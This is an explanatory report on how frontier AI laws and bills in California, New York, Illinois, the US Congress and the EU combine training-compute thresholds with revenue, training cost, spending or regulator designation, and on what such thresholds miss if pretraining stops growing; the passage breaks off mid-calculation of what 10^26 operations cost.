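# Legal triggers for frontier AI rules that combine training compute with cost, revenue, spending or designation

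## What is a hybrid trigger, and how do its parts combine?

Several governments have placed duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. A company may have to publish a safety framework, assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and report serious incidents. Each law contains a trigger, a rule that decides which models or companies the duties apply to, so that they don't fall on every start-up and university laboratory that trains a model. Most triggers start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A hybrid trigger combines training compute with at least one other criterion, such as the cost of training, the company's revenue, its spending on AI or a regulator's decision about a particular model.

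Thresholds are common in other fields of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes their general form, in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue, for example, can be exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, while the Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely than smaller ones. Thresholds are simple, but they impose a sharp cutoff on risk that rises gradually, and officials have to base them on something they can measure.

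### Training compute as the starting point

An Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. The two compute thresholds that matter most in current law are 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model duties at 10^25. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report to the government on models above 10^26.

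Developers use these operations in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model through fine-tuning on smaller, chosen data sets and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Drawing on research from 2023, Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning at the time usually cost only about 1% as much as pretraining.

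A count of training operations can miss inference compute and distillation. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when people run it, including the long reasoning many current models do before answering. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on capability with a small share of the compute.

Lawmakers therefore had to decide which stages to count. Heim and Koessler advised them to count only pretraining, partly because other companies fine-tune the same model many times and re-measuring it each time would be impractical. But Recital 111 of the AI Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also includes the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the total.

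The reasons for starting from compute are mostly practical. A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance because it has to budget for the chips, so a law can attach duties to the run itself, such as protecting the model from theft. Compute is also hard to hide or game. Cloud providers can check how much their machines worked without seeing the training data or the model's design. A developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer facing a capability test can train its model to do badly on the test.

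Training compute also roughly tracks two things regulators care about, how capable a model is and how much it costs to train. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to perform better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler estimated the hardware cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices, so a high compute threshold excludes most small developers.

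### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler also warned regulators not to treat compute as a measure of risk. Compute predicts error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler compared eleven possible metrics and rated training compute only "medium" for its correlation with risk. They rated direct estimates of risk "high", but these are far harder to produce.

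They concluded from this that a crude metric should trigger only low-cost, provisional requirements, and that a regulator needs a better metric before imposing costly ones. So the compute threshold should act as an initial filter. A model that crosses it comes to the regulator's attention and is evaluated, and the results determine which safeguards the developer must keep. A developer might tighten its security in the meantime and relax it again if the evaluation found nothing concerning. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also uses compute as the filter and measured capability as the main reason to demand safeguards. It adds limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, which for now should only inform where the capability thresholds are set, because the estimates are still so unreliable.

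The idea of a hybrid trigger goes back at least to Heim and Koessler, who expected that regulators would need to add other metrics to compute to the extent that scaling laws stopped holding. They wrote that compute could be paired with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. They argued that the first filter must be easy to measure early on, which at the time ruled out capability evaluations and, before release, user numbers.

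Heim and Koessler were partly answering Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that compute thresholds would soon be out of date. Using compute only as a filter makes false alarms a much weaker objection, because later tests can correct them. It helps less with dangerous models that used little compute, since nobody tests models below the threshold. They accepted that such models could exist and looked to other kinds of regulation to cover part of the gap.

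### The four kinds of threshold in the California Report

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues sorted the available thresholds into four kinds:

- Developer-level thresholds concern the company, for example its headcount or revenue.
- Cost-level thresholds concern the resources that went into a model. Training compute belongs here, and so does the $100 million training cost in SB 1047.
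- Model-level thresholds concern what a model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- Impact-level thresholds concern use, such as the number of commercial users.

They advise legislators to begin with the purpose of the law. An exemption by headcount or revenue makes sense for protecting start-ups, while legislators who fear misuse of a particular capability should look at evaluations of that capability. A threshold also has to work in practice, so they ask when the number becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone outside the company can check it. A developer can estimate compute before training, but learns evaluation results only after development and impact only after release. Legislators can hardly regulate how a company handles its training data if the company learns only after release that the rule applied to it. On outside checks,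 they cite New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an earlier AI rule covered them and there was little compliance.

They are mostly critical of developer-level thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. A huge company in another industry could fall under the rules because one department was trying out AI.

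Bommasani and colleagues view compute more favourably but still say that no one should use it alone. Methods for counting it exist, developers know it early, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But models for different kinds of data need very different amounts, better algorithms force frequent revisions to the threshold, and compute does not measure how widely people use a model. The shift of computation from training to inference adds to these problems, as do distillation and synthetic data, which make compute harder to count. If lawmakers do use a compute threshold, Bommasani and colleagues recommend using it as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed. They regard other cost-level measures, including money and data set size, as harder to compare across developers.

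Model-level and impact-level thresholds are most closely tied to the purposes of a safety law, and the report calls them promising, but they are hard to apply in practice. Experts have not yet agreed on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it.

California's legislators adopted part of this advice. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before it starts training. The report went further, urging lawmakers to provide for replacing the metrics themselves as well as the thresholds.

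### Joint and alternative conditions

When a law has two criteria, the word that connects them matters as much as the numbers. For example, a law might combine a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test of $500 million a year. Suppose there are three developers. Aster has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year. Birch has trained a model with the same amount of compute but earns $40 million. Cedar earns $20 billion, but its largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations.

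A compute threshold by itself covers Aster and Birch. If revenue is a joint condition, meaning a developer must exceed both thresholds, the law covers only Aster. If revenue is an alternative condition, meaning that exceeding either threshold is enough, the law covers all three developers.

Adding a joint condition can therefore only remove developers from coverage. Lowering the revenue threshold to one dollar would cover Birch again but not Cedar, however dangerous Cedar's model turned out to be, because that model is below the compute threshold. To cover such models, legislators have to lower the compute threshold, add an alternative condition, or let a regulator designate models itself. More developers would be in Cedar's position if developers stopped increasing pretraining compute.

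The original version of New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois use the same two thresholds but combine them differently. The RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, exceeding either threshold is enough. This broader coverage lets more developers qualify for the bill's protection from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish the required safety documents and follow their own protocols.

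Requiring both revenue and compute also answers half of the California Report's objection to developer-level thresholds. The combined test excludes a supermarket chain with high revenue and no large model, but it still misses a small company with a powerful model, which fails the revenue test.

### Definitions and presumptions

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer above that threshold cannot avoid the law by showing that its model is harmless, and the law does not cover a highly capable model trained with slightly less compute.

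The EU AI Act uses training compute to create a rebuttable presumption, which shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Heim and Koessler point out that the provider may then argue, with evidence, that its model poses no systemic risk.

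The Commission can also reach the same result by designating a model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, test results and the number of business and other users. Designation is an alternative condition, so the EU can cover a model below its compute threshold. California's SB 53 does not provide for designation.

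### Triggers on the model and triggers on the company

SB 53 applies its compute threshold to a model and its revenue test to a company. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains or begins to train a frontier model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Under these two steps, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Birch, in the example above, would therefore have only the lighter duties in California. A strictly entity-based trigger would depend only on the company, not on its models, so it could easily cover Cedar.

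### The laws and bills side by side

Illinois is the third state to adopt a shared template for frontier AI law, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature replaced its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, has the same compute threshold and revenue test, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and that it also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

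Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It adds two conditions that must both be met along with the compute threshold, and it would let the Commerce Department raise any of the figures but never lower them. The bill was still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Further criterion | How it combines with compute |
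|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted 2025) | above 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | joint, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | above 10^26 | compute cost above $100 million | joint |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | above 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | joint, for the heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted 2026) | above 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | joint, for the heavier duties |
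| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | above 10^26 | compute cost above $100 million | alternative |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (federal bill) | above 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | joint, all three required |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (federal bill) | above 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | joint, all three required |
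| EU AI Act | above 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | designation by the Commission under Annex XIII | alternative |

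## What does a compute threshold miss if pretraining stops growing?

A compute threshold works as a filter only while the most capable models are also among those trained with the most compute. A pretraining stall, a hypothesized scenario in which developers stop increasing pretraining compute because the returns no longer justify it, would weaken that link. In August 2025 OpenAI released a smaller model that made many people suspect a stall, though one model from one company doesn't establish it.

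### GPT-5 and the evidence of 2025

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of its GPT models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still beat it on useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI, gave no totals for either model and called the exact numbers uncertain.

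Epoch's explanation is that extra compute had become more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers usually used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these made extra post-training compute worthwhile. Epoch estimates that the techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth, though the estimate is based on limited data and the effect varies by benchmark.

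OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training needs a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good data for it takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, gives a similar account. He believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

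If this is right, pretraining still worked in 2025, but something else worked better per dollar. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested whether pretraining still worked using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, so they differ mostly in size and compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the relationship between compute and benchmark scores across these models predicts, or slightly better. The test is weaker than it looks because it assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and estimates of that ratio differ widely.

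Meanwhile, OpenAI's total compute was growing fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that it grew about 17 times in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A much larger research effort can therefore end in a smaller final run, and a threshold on training compute counts only that run.

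### What happened in 2026

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Once post-training is as large as pretraining, tripling it greatly raises the cost of the whole run, so Epoch expected post-training to keep growing this cheaply for not much more than a year. After that, developers would have to expand total training compute again. Epoch added that shortages of good data or of reinforcement learning environments could hinder this, and that the return to the old trend might not last long.

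OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure with that claim. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that the company trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source.

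These figures allow a rough estimate of Astra's training compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The older H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 120 days would perform about 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations. Blackwell chips are faster, so Astra's total should be higher if all the chips worked on this one model throughout. That would fit Epoch's forecast and put Astra above 10^26, but the estimate does not show how much of the total was pretraining.

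Only informal estimates exist for the other leading closed models of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10^27 operations each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the OpenAI model codenamed Spud, assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10^27 for "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". The first estimate is based on what a company's data centres could have done in the time, and the second is so close to it that it probably rests on the same reasoning.

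No careful public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed flagship model of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Either growth slowed or companies stopped disclosing enough for anyone to measure it, and secrecy seems at least as likely. The evidence supports a pause at one company in 2025 and, more weakly, renewed growth in 2026. It does not support a general stall, but a law written now also has to work in 2030.

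### Four scenarios

What a stall would do to a compute threshold depends on where capability gains come from afterwards. Four scenarios cover the main possibilities:

- In the reinforcement learning scenario, pretraining stops growing but total training compute keeps rising, because developers put more and more reinforcement learning on top.
- In the inference scenario, total training compute stays roughly flat and the gains come from spending more computation each time someone uses the model.
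- In the catch-up scenario, better algorithms or distillation let other developers reach the same capability with far less compute, so that their models stay below the threshold.
- In the plateau scenario, capability itself levels off.

These scenarios can overlap. GPT-5 had some of the first two, since a reasoning model uses more reinforcement learning in training and more computation when it answers. The plateau scenario has the least support at present. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. If capability did level off, a fixed threshold would cover more models every year as computation became cheaper, but the newly covered models would be no more dangerous than the old ones.

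### What each law counts

In the other scenarios, much depends on how each law counts training compute. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act have nearly the same counting rule. The EU's is longer because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers should calculate "cumulative" training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

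| Compute spent on | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original training run | counted | counted | counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counted | counted | counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | not mentioned | not mentioned | counted, unless the data is public |
| Failed experiments | not mentioned | not mentioned | not counted |
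| Training the teacher model in distillation | not mentioned | not mentioned | not counted |
| Inference after release | not mentioned | not mentioned | not counted |

All three rules work fairly well in the reinforcement learning scenario. Suppose a developer always uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and initially uses 1% of that for post-training. If post-training compute grew tenfold every four months, the total would reach 10^26 operations after about eight months. A law that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would never cover this developer.

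There is still some doubt about what counts as reinforcement learning compute. Much of it goes to running the model through a large number of tasks. The US texts include "reinforcement learning" without further detail. The European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data they discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. By the same logic, failed attempts at a task should count too. Compute for training a separate reward model, which scores the attempts, does not count.

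#### Failed experiments and teacher models

The Commission excludes experiments whose only benefit is what the researchers learned from them, as well as safety evaluations. SB 53's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers the original run and later modifications of the model, so it most likely excludes an abandoned side experiment. But an abandoned run above 10^26 could make a company a frontier developer, because the law also covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

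The counting rules leave out the most compute in distillation, where a large model generates training data for a smaller one. Epoch's article on GPT-5 raised the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private data but not the compute used to train the "parent" model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it to generate private data with 10^24, and trains a smaller model on that data with 8 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although its abilities derive from a model trained with 30 times the threshold.

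If the company had started from the teacher's weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, the Commission would have counted all of the teacher's compute. The US texts would probably also distinguish the two cases, because the student would count as a new model rather than a modification of a "preceding foundation model", but no court has ruled on this.

#### Modification by another company

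A company can also take someone else's published model and train it further. Under SB 53, the modified model's total seems to include the original run, which could exceed 10^26 by itself. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train the model, so a company that adds a little fine-tuning to a very large open model doesn't become one. The FRONTIER Act's definition is less explicit on this point.

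In the EU, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model already carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative test because a given modification takes more compute on a bigger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the rule will matter mainly if outside companies start doing very large amounts of reinforcement learning on open models.

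The original provider gets no such allowance, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model. A provider that released a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and later added 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have to notify the Commission. The provider may estimate compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

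#### Inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches duties to inference. It illustrates the problem with a capability that would take 10^26 training operations if the model had to answer in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could sample many answers or reason for longer. The paper reports no experiment to support these figures.

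*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one to four between training and inference compute, expects inference's share to grow, and recommends including inference in any measure of performance. This is sensible for that purpose but hard to turn into a legal trigger. The developer cannot know before training how long users will let the model reason, and another company may run the model. Total inference compute also grows with the number of customers, so a weak but popular chatbot could need more than a powerful model with few users.

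Adding a longer reasoning mode to a smaller model would be unlikely to bring it under the FRONTIER Act, even though the act counts compute for any "other substantial modification". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines that term elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a new feature. A longer reasoning mode could well be a new feature, but the definition concerns models already above the threshold, and switching on the mode takes little or no training compute. For a covered model, the change could lead to a fresh risk assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to issue more precise criteria.

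### Which models are above 10^25 and 10^26

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models, released up to about mid-2025, that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train. It could not confidently place another 22 below that threshold. The list includes models from Meta, Google, Mistral, ByteDance and Saudi Aramco.

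Far fewer are above 10^26. Epoch's estimates, with its own confidence labels, include:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2 × 10^25 | high precision, preliminary |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | high precision |
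| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | low precision |
| o1 and o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | probably above 10^25, no figure | speculative |

Grok 4 would join the top of the table at about 5 × 10^26, making xAI the only developer with a firm estimate above SB 53's threshold. Epoch's plausible range for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may well be below the threshold.

Where developers give no details about chips or data, Epoch often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also assumes a stable relationship between compute and performance. Epoch doesn't apply it to reasoning models such as o1, because their performance also depends on inference compute. Outsiders therefore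 can't use this method to check the kind of model that would become more common if pretraining stopped growing.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by up to a factor of ten, and the legal threshold lies between them. Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations appears to be based on benchmark scores. If so, the method would underestimate the compute of a model that disappointed on benchmarks. tmychow's assumption that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 gives about 2 × 10^26. A LessWrong discussion under *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 and GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times as much, which implies 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26.

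GPT-5's status is also uncertain. If Epoch is right about GPT-4.5 and right that GPT-5 took less training compute, then OpenAI's best model of August 2025 was below 10^26 and would not have been a frontier model under SB 53. OpenAI's revenue would not have changed that, because revenue counts only in combination with the compute threshold. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer because of another model, but the duty to publish a transparency report at release applies to new frontier models, so it would not have covered GPT-5.

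Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, wrongly states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, released in February 2025, is more than four times the threshold, and Epoch has high confidence in it. Even Epoch's low estimate for GPT-4.5 is more than half the threshold. Brookings also writes that five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, already fall under the law. If no current model met the threshold, that could be true only if those companies had begun training larger models that nobody outside knew about, because a company without a frontier model is not a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

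The number of covered models should rise even if the largest runs stop growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The conservative scenario is close to a stall, in which companies finish the data centres under construction, investment levels off, and only about three models a year come near the largest run. Even in that scenario, Epoch projected 61 models above 10^26 by 2030, compared with 235 in the median scenario. The projections count only new training runs, so a base model and its later reasoning version count once.

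### Getting the same capability with less compute

A compute threshold works worst if models trained below it catch up with the frontier, because capable models then never come to the regulator's attention. Recent evidence points in this direction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. If the LessWrong estimates for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 are about right, some strong open models were trained with roughly a thirtieth of the compute set by SB 53's threshold.

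*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer operations, or roughly half of what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so this implies that V4 Pro Base took about 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold before counting post-training. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute and reports that it beat every available open base model.

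These are a company's claims about its own product, and they compare how well models predict unseen text (measured in "bits per byte", where lower is better), not how well they find software vulnerabilities or plan experiments. The advantage ranged from 15 to 127 times, depending on the rival model and the kind of text. But if even a 15-fold advantage held for useful tasks, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using less than 10^25, and stay below both the Californian and European thresholds.

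As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross a compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms also allow dangerous capabilities to appear in models trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, regardless of who has the legal power to change it.

### Hooker's critique and what has happened since

Sara Hooker made much of this argument in 2024, when the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order was less than a year old. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari summarises her as arguing, in part, that thresholds ignore optimisation at inference time and that capability depends on how people use a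 model as well as how developers train it.

One defence against such criticism is to use compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed. According to Ansari, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference compute than would normally be efficient. Pistillo and colleagues still support thresholds as a practical tool, as long as regulators add capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

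Since then Hooker has been largely right about the technology. Reasoning models arrived within months, GPT-5 beat a model that had probably taken more compute, and the developers of open models stayed close behind. Her prediction that thresholds will fail to reduce risk is harder to judge. California adopted a 10^26 threshold, New York and Illinois followed, and the companies most people worry about seem to be training models near or above it. The case for using thresholds as a filter is strongest when the threshold is low. The EU's 10^25 threshold would probably still have covered GPT-5, but California's may have missed it.

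Neither line covers inference. Ansari regards the framework by Erben and colleagues for defining, measuring and updating the EU's threshold as the most detailed technical defence of the approach, but even that framework covers only training and treats inference as an open problem.

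## How did the $100 million training-cost tests work?

Before lawmakers settled on company revenue as the second criterion, two states tried adding a training-cost test to the compute threshold. California's SB 1047, passed by the legislature in August 2024, and the version of New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025 both started from models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. Neither test took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York replaced its test before the act's start date.

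Both bills covered a model only if it met the cost test as well as the compute threshold, so the cost test could only remove models from coverage. It was meant to reassure start-ups and universities. The number of models it removed depended on the price of computation, which neither legislature controlled.

### The definition in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". The developer had to calculate the cost from the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", but the figure only had to be one it had "reasonably assessed".

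The words "of which" tie the cost to the computing power, so salaries and data did not count. Fixing the price at the start of training mattered because a developer had to protect a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it.

Lower thresholds applied to fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, complained that it covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The August 15 amendments added the $10 million condition, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stresses that no government agency could change that condition.

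The original developer also had duties for "covered model derivatives", but the final text, read literally, counted a fine-tuned copy as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy stripped of its safeguards with $50,000 of fine-tuning was apparently not a derivative. This gap was probably smaller in practice, because the developer still had to address the risks of later modifications in its safety protocol.

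From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both compute figures every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen with consumer prices from 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) presented this limit as a safeguard, since only the legislature could alter the $100 million threshold.

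### Why cost replaced similar performance

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had no cost condition when it was introduced in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as well as models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for the best models. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

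Similar performance was therefore an alternative condition, which could have covered a distilled model or one that reached the same level with a tenth of the compute. As algorithms improved, the bill would have covered smaller and smaller training runs. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining that its model would not have hazardous capabilities, for example because it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked those capabilities.

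The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but start-ups and academics worried that it would apply to them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, acknowledged these concerns in May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) and was considering a new definition of a covered model. At that point he used the $100 million figure only to describe what the largest models cost. Soon afterward, at an event covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, he announced that it would become a condition in the definition, saying, "We're not looking to cover startups."

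A dollar threshold let a start-up know before training whether the bill would cover its model, which a benchmark comparison could not do. The bill also left the choice of benchmarks to industry practice and standards bodies.

The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote with dismay in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." But thezvi hoped the change would matter little in practice, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and anything cheaper would probably be less capable than a model the bill already covered.

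### What 10^26 operations cost

If a developer gets 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chips, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. The number of chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations is then:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million

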